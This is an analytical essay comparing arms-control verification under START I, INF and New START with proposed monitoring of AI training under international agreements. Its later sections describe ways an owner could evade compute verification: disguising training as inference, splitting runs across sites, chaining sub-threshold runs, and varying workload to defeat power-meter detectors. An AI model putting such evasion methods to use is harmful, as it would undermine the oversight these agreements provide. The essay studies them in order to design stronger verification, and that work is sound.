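| First missile leaves an undeclared factory | 90 days before |
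| Crews start digging a silo | Within 5 days |
| Mobile launcher relocates | 24 hours before departure, and within 48 hours of arrival |
| Spare missile moves between facilities | Within 48 hours of arrival |
| Conversion or elimination of a weapon begins | 30 days before |

The governments sent the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which kept them in continuous contact. The recipient had an hour to acknowledge each notice.

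Many notices were due only after the event. Advance notice mattered most for events the other side might want to watch, such as the destruction of a missile. An owner could send a false notice or none at all, but a false notice gave inspectors a specific claim they could disprove. If the owner reported moving a particular missile from a depot to a base, inspectors could go to the base and look for that missile's identifier.

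### What inspectors did at the base

Baseline inspections checked whether the original list was accurate. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allows them between 85 and 205 days after the treaty's entry into force. The parties first agreed on days 45 to 165, according to the American commentary *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, but later postponed the period.

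The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the country, without naming the site. The team named the site between 4 and 48 hours after the planned arrival time. Within an hour of that, the hosts had to stop removing missiles, launchers or anything large enough to conceal them. They then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. The hosts therefore had at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection, but no more than an hour to remove missiles once they knew which site had been chosen.

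At our base, crews would have had 18 hours from the start of the baseline inspection to bring launchers back from the forest. Inspectors could visit all three restricted areas and read the identifiers on the missiles. They had to confirm the declared numbers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* also required them to confirm that there were no other missiles or launchers at the site.

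After the baseline period, each side could make 15 data update inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. These were less thorough than the baseline inspections. A team of up to ten people normally had 24 hours, and at our base it could visit only the maintenance facility and one of the three restricted areas. The team chose the area after arriving, so a single visit had a one-in-three chance of finding an extra launcher hidden in one of them.

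Inspectors could count missiles without understanding how they worked, and much of their equipment was simple. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* gives each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones.

### Closing the base

If Russia decided to close the base, it first had to remove the missiles and support equipment and destroy the launchers' shelters. It could keep the launchers at another declared base or destroy them at a special facility while inspectors watched. To destroy a launcher, crews cut up the mechanism that raised the missile and shortened the vehicle's frame by at least 78 centimetres. The treaty also banned reattaching the pieces. According to the American commentary, negotiators added this ban because Soviet crews had welded sections back onto some SS-23 launchers after eliminating them under the INF Treaty.

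Once the owner reported that the base had closed, the other side had 60 days to carry out one close-out inspection. Afterwards it could return at short notice to check that the site was still out of use. Each side could make three such visits a year across all the other's former facilities. This quota was small, but an owner who reused an old base would have been putting missiles at a site whose layout the other side already knew.

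### New facilities and suspect sites

A new base went through much the same process. The owner gave 30 days' notice, and the other side could inspect the base within 60 days of the formal notice that added it to the list. For a silo, the owner had up to five days after digging began to report it, which was presumably soon enough because a silo took months to finish.

START I also provided for "suspect-site" inspections, but only at an agreed list of places where somebody might secretly assemble mobile missiles, including any factory where continuous monitoring had ended. Inspectors therefore could not use this right to search for missiles at an undeclared site. Each visit counted as one of the 15 data update inspections. The parties could also shorten the list, and the U.S. Department of Defense's index of the commission's agreements includes one that removed the facility at Bershet'.

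### Monitoring at the factory gate

Both the INF Treaty and START I let monitors live beside missile factories, because a state that cheated would have needed missiles as well as a place to hide them. The best-known post was at Votkinsk, in the western Urals, where American monitors arrived in July 1988. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25.

Harahan records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. The monitors stayed after that because a factory making SS-25s might still have been able to make SS-20s.

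Under START I, the monitors' job was to help count the mobile missiles that the factory produced. The owner had to fence the site, and up to 30 monitors could watch it around the clock. They checked only vehicles and containers that could hold a missile or its first stage. A missile began to count under the treaty when it first left the factory, so the other side could keep a running account:

missiles now = missiles declared at the start + missiles leaving factories − missiles destroyed or fired in tests

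A surplus missile therefore had to come from an undeclared factory or from stock that the owner had left out of its first declaration. Monitoring Votkinsk could not rule out either, but a factory would have been much harder to hide than a single missile.

Having foreigners live beside a missile factory also created a security risk. A government could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but a proposed inspector only for a serious one, such as a criminal conviction. According to the American commentary, the rules differed because inspectors stayed for less time and had less freedom of movement.

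### New START's smaller system

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Inspections could begin 60 days later. Each side could carry out up to 18 a year, according to an official fact sheet republished by Defence IQ. Up to ten of these could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight could be Type Two, at places such as depots and test ranges.

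START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year in the main categories: 15 data updates, 10 counts of the warheads on a missile, and 3 visits to former sites. Under New START, one Type One inspection could both check a base's data and count the warheads on one missile, which took two inspections under START I. If each Type One inspection is counted as two, New START's annual quota also comes to 28. There were also fewer places to inspect under New START, with about 35 Russian facilities compared with about 70 in the Soviet Union when START I was signed.

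The larger loss was the monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, which American monitors left when START I expired in December 2009. New START replaced them with a requirement for 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory. Analysts could use the notices to decide when to look, but no monitors remained at the gate to confirm that Russia had reported every missile.

The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. By then they had carried out 328, almost exactly the number the quotas allowed for nine years. Notices continued, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000. For almost three years, each side kept updating a list that the other could no longer check on the ground.

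In August 2022, as the two governments discussed resuming inspections, Russia exempted its facilities from inspection. It complained that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling, which the United States denied. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it stopped sending notices and half-yearly data. In response, the United States withheld its own half-yearly data and, from June 2023, most of its notices.

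Russia said it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which did not end when New START expired in February 2026. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The notices help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they do not show how many missiles are at any base. Each government again relies mainly on its satellites and other intelligence to count those missiles, as it did in 1972.

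### One data centre through the same cycle

The table shows how an AI agreement might apply START I's cycle to a data centre with 100 megawatts for its servers. It compares each of five events with the nearest START I rule.

| Event | Nearest START I rule | What somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking | New silo: notice within 5 days of the first digging | Satellite photographs of the building, substation and cooling plant |
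| Power-up | No close equivalent | The grid connection and generators, before the chips run |
| Chip delivery | Spare missile: notice within 48 hours of arrival, with its identifier | Serial numbers, against the factory's records |
| Change of use | Change of a facility's function: 30 days' notice | Network links and records of the chips' work, but little from outside |
| Closure | Close-out inspection within 60 days, then short-notice visits | Empty racks, disconnected power and where the chips went |

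START I's deadlines suit ground-breaking and closure fairly well, because construction is slow and a closed site is easy to recognise. The other events would need stricter rules.

A 60-day window for inspecting a new facility would be far too long. In that time, 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit about 50 times at the speed assumed in earlier sections. Inspectors would have to visit after the chips arrived but before the owner switched them on. Power-up is therefore probably the most useful trigger for a notice, though missiles had no equivalent.

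Requiring thirty days' notice of a change of use would be hard to apply to AI chips, because an owner can switch them from inference to training with a few commands. Under START I, turning a depot into a missile base was a physical change that took time. An AI agreement could instead require notice of each large training run, which the owner has to plan anyway.

The inspected hall might hold about 78,000 H100s in 9,800 servers. Ten inspectors working ten hours each, at a minute per server, would check 6,000. They could not check every server in one START-length visit, but a random sample would be enough to detect a large shortage. They could also count the links between servers and look for empty rack space with power. They would have to open some servers, because a label does not prove which chips are inside.

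START I's inspectors could ignore any room or box too small for a missile. A size rule would not work for chips, because one fits in a briefcase. But thousands of running chips need a lot of power and cooling, so negotiators could let inspectors enter any room whose electricity supply exceeds a set limit. The owner could then keep ordinary offices closed to them.

A data centre that had lost its chips but kept its power and cooling could be running again within weeks, so removing the chips could not be the only test of closure. The agreement would have to either require the owner to disconnect the power or allow more return visits than START I's three a year.

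### Counting chips at the factory

A gate like the one at Votkinsk would make the register harder to falsify, because inspectors could check it against independent production figures. The best place for the gate would probably be the plants that package chips with their memory, since a bare chip from the fabrication plant is not yet a usable product. For the same reason, inspectors under START I monitored final assembly, except for missiles that the owner kept in stages.

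The production of advanced AI chips is also concentrated. Outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a few monitoring posts could cover much of the supply. But Taiwan's government might not be a party to an American-Chinese agreement, whereas Votkinsk belonged to the state that the Americans were inspecting. China would also have to admit monitors to its own plants, where it is trying to catch up with foreign rivals and has secrets to protect.

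The number of chips is a bigger problem. Missile factories produced dozens or perhaps hundreds of missiles a year, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have meant less than one missile a year. If chip plants shipped five million chips a year, the same error rate would leave 5,000 unaccounted for annually, and the missing chips would exceed the MIRI limit within days.

Serial numbers would help trace such errors, but monitors would also have to account for chips that failed testing. Like the monitors at Votkinsk, they could not count anything made before they arrived. Owners would have to declare the millions of chips already in use, and the other side would have to check that declaration some other way.

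### What inspections give away

Inspecting a data centre would be more intrusive than counting and measuring missiles. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each added assurance may expose valuable information. He considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. A monitor who checked those runs might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, which sites did national-security work, and how a company organised its training.

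Daley's main claim is that attempts to solve this can make it worse:

1. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave the other side less certain that the government is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand more proof.
4. More proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

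Software that detects a banned run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, and better AI could speed this up. A government would have to consider what a rival might infer from stored records years later, with better tools.

Daley's historical example is the failed attempt at a comprehensive nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

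START I suggests that the loop is not inevitable. Less than 30 years later, the same two governments agreed to dozens of inspections a year and permanent monitors at factories. Politics had changed a lot, but the declared list probably helped too. Inspectors under a test ban would have gone wherever there was a suspicious tremor, whereas START I restricted both missiles and inspectors to listed sites, which the hosts could prepare.

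The hosts also controlled much of what inspectors took home. The hosts operated the cameras, taking two photographs of any disputed object so that each side could keep one. They could impound equipment that might serve another purpose, and inspectors could speak to staff only through escorts. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency said the inspections themselves would be closed to the press, as "privileged data" between governments.

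These precautions come close to what Daley calls filterability. He wants monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Paired photographs under START I met part of this standard using paper and film.

Supporters of confidentiality-preserving inspection want to do the same for computation. In one version, the chips keep signed records of their work, and a machine that both sides trust checks a random part of a training run. The inspectors learn only whether that part matched the declaration. In another, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data.

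Daley accepts that such methods could reduce the exposure. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks no one has yet shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Even a series of yes-or-no answers could reveal how often a company trains new models, especially if a rival compared the answers with satellite images and hiring records.

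Reporting less often would hide that pattern but delay detection. If the trusted machine reported once a month, an owner could complete a banned run between reports. Daley writes that a system that detects a banned run only after the owner has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The machine could instead keep routine results sealed and alert the other side at once if it found a violation. Both governments would then have to trust the machine not to miss violations or raise false alarms, and no missile treaty required them to rely on a device in that way.

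## Test ranges and the idea of declared training sites

A missile that has never flown is of little use to a government, because nobody knows whether it works. Designers usually fly a new ICBM a dozen times or more before they trust it, and the heat and light of each flight make it hard to hide. If the flights start from a test range, a listed site for test launches, the other side can have radars, ships and listening posts ready.

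An observer also gets several chances to record a flight. If it had only an even chance of recording any one flight, its chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand.

Some AI proposals would similarly allow large training runs only at declared sites, with inspectors present. The inspectors would need evidence as informative as a missile's flight.

### Ranges for missile defence

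Article IV of the ABM Treaty exempts systems used for development or testing from the deployment limits if they are at "current or additionally agreed test ranges" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). Each side could have no more than 15 launchers across all its test ranges, too few to defend much.

The article did not name the ranges. In April 1972 the American delegation listed the ones it knew of: White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation offered no list and answered that each side could identify the other's ranges by its own technical means.

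That left room to argue about which ranges were "current". In 1975 the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where its test missiles came down. When the Americans objected, Soviet officials said that Kamchatka had already been a test range in 1972. One radar so far from Moscow mattered little militarily, but the same argument could have justified building others. In an agreed statement of 1978, the two governments named the ranges, including Kamchatka.

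### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

A country can also hide a deployment at a test range, because test missiles and deployed missiles look alike. The hardest case involved the SS-16, the mobile ICBM that shared two rocket stages with the SS-20. In SALT II the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. It had already tested the missile at Plesetsk, a range in northern Russia that also had operational missiles and space launchers. American analysts suspected that SS-16s had stayed there, ready for use, after the tests stopped.

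In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the activity at Plesetsk was a "probable violation", but that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and the government could not reach a definitive conclusion. SALT II had also never entered into force, which complicated the legal case. For the years up to 1981, the report relied on the general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty awaiting ratification, and after that on a political commitment.

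Satellites could photograph vehicles and shelters, but a launcher is deployed only if it has a working missile and a crew with orders to fire it. Leftover test equipment might have looked much the same as a deployed launcher. The SS-16 had also not flown for years, so by the usual standard it was a doubtful weapon. In late 1985 the administration reported that the Soviets had probably replaced the SS-16 equipment with equipment for a different ICBM, which ended the problem without establishing whether the SS-16 had been deployed.

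Some Russian accounts published since the Cold War describe about 40 SS-16 launchers on regular duty around Plesetsk from 1976. These accounts are hard to confirm, but if they are right, the American finding was correct and the press report that Senator Glenn cited in 1979 was roughly correct.

### START I's limits on ranges

START I avoided much of this argument by limiting how many missiles and launchers could be at test ranges, whatever they were for. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives these limits for each side:

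| At all test ranges combined | First seven years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles | 35 | 25 |
| Fixed test launchers | 25 | 20 |
| Mobile test launchers | 20 | 20 |
| All test launchers | 45 | 40 |

Forty mobile launchers at Plesetsk would have broken these limits even if all of them had been for testing, so nobody would have had to find out the crews' orders to establish a violation.

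Test launchers had to stay at test ranges, except for rail-mobile ones, whose movement sometimes had to be tested on ordinary track. Only one train, with up to three launchers, could leave a range at a time, and it had to return to the same range within 30 days without visiting any other facility.

Deployed mobile launchers could visit a range, for example to fire a test missile. An owner could count a visiting launcher either as a test launcher or as still deployed. If it still counted as deployed, it had to leave within 45 days. No more than three road-mobile and three rail-mobile launchers counted this way could be at a range at once. Without these limits, an owner could have kept a permanent force at the range by calling every launcher a visitor.

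The treaty also banned concealment at test ranges, although it allowed concealment at missile bases. During a test, a country could not hide which missile went with which launcher. The link between missile and launcher became important in the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian missile that the United States said had flown from both fixed and mobile launchers at one site.

### Flight-test data

Instruments on a missile under test measure its acceleration, fuel use and other properties, and the missile radios these readings, called telemetry, to the ground. The other side wanted telemetry because it helped reveal what a missile could carry. When a missile releases a warhead, for instance, its mass falls and its motion changes slightly, which helps analysts count the releases.

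SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only when this impeded verification, and the two governments disagreed about when it did. Article X of START I was much stricter. It required each party to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile, without encryption, jamming or a narrow beam that only its own receivers could pick up. It also banned storing the readings in a capsule for later recovery. After each flight, the testing party had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them.

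These obligations applied wherever the flight began, so they also covered missiles fired from submarines at sea, which could not be limited to a list of test ranges. The tester still chose what to measure, but the other side could record the broadcast and compare it with the tapes, so it did not have to rely on the tester's account of what had been sent.

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate the data from up to 11 flights a year. If a type of missile had flown with a mechanism for releasing several warheads, no more than four of these flights could involve that type. A flight that used both methods counted as two flights. Each side could therefore keep the data from some tests private, but would have found it difficult to develop a whole new missile that way.

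The data mattered because tests affected how many warheads a missile was counted as carrying. In general, a new type was counted as carrying the largest number it had flown with. A country might have tried to keep this number low by practising the release manoeuvre with nothing attached, so START I counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead.

Another rule covered a large new missile tested with a single small warhead. The missile's minimum warhead count was 40 per cent of the payload it could deliver, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead it had carried in tests, rounded down. A missile that could deliver 1,200 kilograms and had flown with one 110-kilogram warhead would have counted as carrying at least four, because 40 per cent of its payload is 480 kilograms, and 480 divided by 110 is about 4.4. The rule prevented the owner from testing the missile with one warhead, adding three more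 later and still counting it as carrying one.

### What the MIRI draft requires of a training run

The MIRI draft treaty does for training roughly what START I did for test launches, but with much more control. Article V already requires all but the smallest clusters to be in declared facilities. Article IV then restricts what owners can train there:

| Operations in the run | Training a new model from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
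|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed without a report | Allowed without a report |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The lower limit for further training exists mainly because of models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so an agreement could not recall them, but it could stop owners from improving them much.

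Before a run above 10²², a government has to give the coalition's technical body all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices home.

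START I gave neither side such a veto, and a government could fly as many missiles as it liked. A closer precedent, which Scher and colleagues cite, is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited an activity by both size and place, as the MIRI draft does. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons and confined them to declared areas. It also provided for the exchange of geological data, so that each side could estimate the yield of the other's bombs from the tremor.

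Approval would also take far more work than watching missile tests. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 1,000 H100s perform 10²² operations in under three hours, so a medium-sized site could need several approvals a day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the draft's examples of continuous supervision, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. An AI training site would probably need more resident inspectors than that.

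The draft's definitions also leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total. If each run is counted separately, an owner could make a hundred runs of just under 10²² operations, each continuing from the last, and reach nearly 10²⁴ without reporting any of them. Inspectors at a declared site might notice, because Article VII gives them continuous oversight of how the chips are used. But the agreement should close this gap explicitly, as START I did for practice releases.

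### Why a training run is harder to watch

A flight test shows whether a weapon works, whereas a training run creates the model itself. After a secret missile test, a government still has to build more missiles and deploy them, but it can copy a secretly trained model the same day. For this reason, START I's quota of 11 private flights was tolerable, but a quota of even one private training run above the limit would not be.

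A training run also gives off no public signal comparable to a rocket's flight. A satellite might detect heat and an electricity supply, but a data centre serving customers has both. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a government controlling its data centres might disguise training as inference. It might also split a large run among several small, innocent-looking sites.

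An AI treaty could borrow START I's separation of test ranges from missile bases. The parties could name a few training sites, allow fast links between groups of servers only there, and restrict every other site to slower links. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body limit those links. Inspectors at the other sites could then check cables and switches instead of working out what the chips are computing.

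Scher and Thiergart think such limits are harder to fake than other simple measurements of chips, and that existing technology could probably implement them. They also see many drawbacks, including that the limits depend on current training methods. If developers learned to train well over slow links, the distinction between the two kinds of site would disappear.

Reinforcement learning already weakens the idea of declared training sites. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so an owner could do much of it at a site that is supposed only to serve customers, then send the results to a training site.

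It also complicates the count. By a common approximation, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token, which is a word or part of a word, and 6N to learn from one. Suppose a developer generates four tokens for every one it uses in training. Generation then takes 8N operations for every 6N of learning, so a run that uses 6 × 10²² operations for learning would use another 8 × 10²² for generation. The learning alone is below the draft's limit of 10²³ for an existing model, but the total of 1.4 × 10²³ is above it.

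The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that the run's total computation matters, but the draft is not explicit about this. If generation counts toward the total, inspectors have to follow the work across sites. Otherwise, a developer can leave out more than half of the computation in this example.

### What could replace flight-test data

Scher and colleagues cite START I's telemetry as a precedent for checking how chips are used. No single kind of record from a data centre would do the same job, but several together might come close:

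| START I | Possible equivalent for a training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast, which the other side could record | Readings from a power meter outside the owner's control | Different kinds of work can produce similar readings |
| Tapes after the flight | Logs from the chips and saved checkpoints | The owner's own equipment produces them |
| Data for interpreting the tapes | Training code and data | They contain trade or military secrets |

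The power meter is the most direct substitute for the broadcast. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

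On simulated data, the detector used five minutes of readings to identify at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of inference periods as training.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways to hide a run, and only one defeated the detector. By varying the amount of work in each step very widely, an operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false alarm for one innocent run in a thousand. A long run therefore gives an observer repeated chances to detect it, much as a series of test flights did.

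In small experiments, hiding training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. If the same held at larger scale, 10,000 H100s that could complete a 10²⁴-operation run in 28 hours would need about two to four days to get the same result secretly. That would give the detector more time, though an operator might accept the delay.

These results come from simulated power readings, and readings from a real data centre may be messier. The detector recognises a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It also looks for a run that dominates the site, and it was meant to ignore the small training runs that used 5 per cent of peak AI power in the simulated innocent data centre. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5 per cent would be about 5,000 chips, enough to exceed the MIRI limit in a little over two days.

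Readings from the chips themselves can be more detailed but easier to manipulate. Kimpson and colleagues cite a method that used such readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

Baker and colleagues would use power readings differently, to check whether the owner has declared all computation. A small computer cluster that both sides trust first rechecks parts of the declared work, much as in the confidential inspections discussed earlier. Inspectors then use the power readings to estimate the site's total computation. If the declared work falls well short of that total, the owner has to explain the rest.

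This method would have to be very precise to detect a single banned run. In a week, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed here, so an error of 2 per cent would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a whole banned run. The method is better suited to the much larger activities that Baker and colleagues have in mind. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 40 times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows.

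For that scale, they describe six largely separate ways of checking. Three are technical, including the power readings, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also depend on staff being willing to talk, whereas START I's telemetry did not.

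Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the harsher assumptions that developers will be able to spread a large run over many sites with little loss, and that rapid progress in algorithms will make small amounts of computation more powerful. Naming a few training sites would then accomplish little, because any data centre could contribute to a run. They would put special verification hardware in small data centres as well as large ones. A separate data centre that both sides had checked would process each side's confidential records without revealing them to the other. Under this scheme, the two sides would agree on a site for checking, and training could happen at any site with the hardware.

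The two proposals overlap, since Baker and colleagues also want trusted clusters. Their approach would be cheaper for an agreement that covered only the largest training runs, but limits as low as MIRI's would require Harack and colleagues' wider coverage. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

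An agreement signed before then would need an interim rule. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, and inspectors would then confirm that they stay off. A power meter is well suited to that simpler task. Owners with legitimate work to do would lose the use of their chips, which would give them a reason to help develop better methods and an even stronger reason to oppose the agreement.

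## Bans on basing abroad, at sea and in orbit

A list of training sites is of little use if some of the chips are in a country that refuses inspectors. START I avoided this problem for missiles by banning them from other countries, the surface of the sea, the seabed and orbit. American and Chinese AI companies already use data centres abroad, so an AI agreement would have to either forbid this or arrange inspections there.

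### What the treaties ruled out

Article V(28) of START I, in the US State Department's text, is a single sentence in which each party promises not to base its strategic arms outside its national territory. Article V(18) bans producing, testing or deploying several kinds of system, including:

- ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on surface ships or floating launchers
- launchers for ballistic or cruise missiles on the bed of the sea or of inland waters, including launchers that crawl along the bottom
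- systems for putting nuclear weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction, into a full or partial orbit.

The table compares these rules with those in SALT II and New START. The SALT II rules come from the copy of the treaty at the American Presidency Project, and the New START rules come from the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| | SALT II | START I | New START |
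|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign territory | No general ban, but no circumvention through other states | No basing | No basing |
| Surface ships | No ballistic missiles above 600 km | No ballistic missiles above 600 km | Deployed launchers for submarine missiles only on submarines |
| Seabed | No launchers | No launchers | No separate ban |
| Orbit | No nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons | No separate ban |

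New START's lack of a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit mattered little, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans them there. Its lack of a seabed ban reopened a gap, at least on paper, because the Seabed Treaty of 1971 does not restrict a coastal state within 12 miles of its own shore. SALT II and START I had extended the ban to that strip.

### Why close off whole regions?

The text of START I includes no reasons for these bans, so we have to infer their purpose from their effects. One effect was to preserve warning time. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, while a missile fired from a neighbouring country or a ship offshore might arrive in ten minutes.

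The Soviet Union had also built a missile that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing a circuit. It could approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars faced north. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to remove these missiles from their 18 launchers at the Tyura-Tam test range and dismantle 12 of the launchers. The Soviets could have converted the other six for testing.

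Warning time cannot be the whole explanation, because submarines remained legal and can also fire from close to an enemy's coast. The ban on foreign basing covered only strategic arms. Article V(28) would not have applied to the missiles that the Soviet Union sent to Cuba in 1962, because their range was too short for them to count as ICBMs. The INF Treaty had already abolished such missiles.

The ban on basing abroad also kept the weapons where inspectors had a right to go. Inspecting a base in a third country would have required that country's consent, as became clear when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The breakup left many Soviet strategic missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Russia could not admit American inspectors. In May 1992 those three countries, Russia and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all five parties to START I. The protocol treated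 the territory of the four former Soviet states as one for the treaty's purposes.

The bans also covered places that neither satellites nor inspectors could reach. A launcher on the seabed would have been hard to find and even harder to visit. START I banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, apparently for the same reason. The Soviet Union had underground structures at three places on its northern and Pacific coasts, which it used for other purposes. It promised in START I's agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, never to make these structures accessible to watercraft of any size.

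Access seems the best explanation of the three, because it covers all four regions and fits the exceptions reasonably well.

### Submarines, bombers and allies

A submarine on patrol is about as hard to find as a launcher on the seabed, but it has to return to port, where the other side could count its launch tubes. START I also barred the parties from putting such tubes into submarines built for other purposes. Each side therefore knew roughly how many missiles the other had at sea, but not where they were. Both accepted this because submarines gave them a secure second strike.

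The treaties permitted patrols by distinguishing where a weapon is based from where it is at a given moment. The New START commentary describes a base as a permanent facility that supports a weapon's routine operations. A submarine visiting a foreign port was still based at home, and New START expressly allowed such visits.

Bombers could also go abroad temporarily. Under START I, a government that kept bombers abroad for more than 30 days had to tell the other side before the 30 days ended. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to report this within 48 hours.

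The exception for allies was much looser. The parties agreed not to transfer strategic arms to third states, but exempted any "patterns of cooperation" that existed when they signed. The best known was the American supply of submarine missiles to Britain. The exemption named no country and set no number, but both sides knew what it meant because only one or two such arrangements existed. In an AI agreement, similar words might cover thousands of existing cloud contracts, so negotiators would do better to list the exempted sites by name, as START I did for certain depots.

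### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for inspecting one country's assets on another's soil. Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties, but many of the missiles were in allied countries. The Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that Soviet inspectors would verify 429 American missiles at bases in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy. The Soviet Union also had missiles in allied countries, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

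Three days after the signing in December 1987, the United States made a separate agreement with those four hosts and the Netherlands, which had prepared a base but received no missiles. The text is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). An inspection at RAF Molesworth, one of the two British missile bases, would have gone as follows:

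1. Well in advance, the United States gave Britain the Soviet list of inspectors. Britain had 15 days to object to anyone with a criminal record or a past expulsion, and 25 days to issue visas valid for at least two years.
2. When the Soviet Union announced an inspection, the United States told Britain at once. Britain had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan.
3. The team landed at RAF Greenham Common, the other British missile base. At least an hour before it left for Molesworth, the United States told Britain where it was going.
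4. Britain chose the route, but had to get the team to Molesworth within nine hours of the Soviet Union's naming the site.
5. The inspectors had 24 hours there, with a possible extension of eight.

British officials escorted the inspectors throughout their stay, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. The hosts could also examine the inspectors' equipment and have anyone who broke the rules removed from the list of inspectors.

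Under the agreement, the United States remained fully answerable to the Soviet Union for its missiles in Europe, and the host countries took on only the duties they had expressly accepted. In return, the United States needed the hosts' consent before agreeing to any change in the inspection rules that affected them. Britain also exchanged notes directly with the Soviet Union. The arrangement took effect with the treaty in June 1988 and was to last 13 years.

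Most of the steps a reluctant host could have used to stall, such as visas and objections to individuals, were over before anyone named a site. An AI agreement could copy this sequence almost unchanged.

The politics would be harder to copy, because the five hosts were American allies and the inspections would end with the missiles gone. A country that hosts data centres expects to keep them and may have close ties with both sides.

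### Compute outside the owner's territory

The table separates the capacity companies had in operation from the capacity they had announced. Construction is fast, so some of the announced capacity may have opened since the dates given.

| Place | In operation | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| The Gulf | Microsoft's chips in the UAE, equal to 21,500 A100s by November 2025; Amazon's cloud sites in the UAE and Bahrain | A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including one gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners; large sites in Saudi Arabia |
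| Southeast Asia | Data centres where Alibaba and ByteDance were training models, as the Financial Times reported in November 2025 | An AI hub in Malaysia, which ByteDance planned in 2024 |
| Undersea and floating | Small Chinese sites off Hainan and Shanghai; an American barge in California, opened in 2021 | Expansion of the Shanghai site to 24 megawatts |
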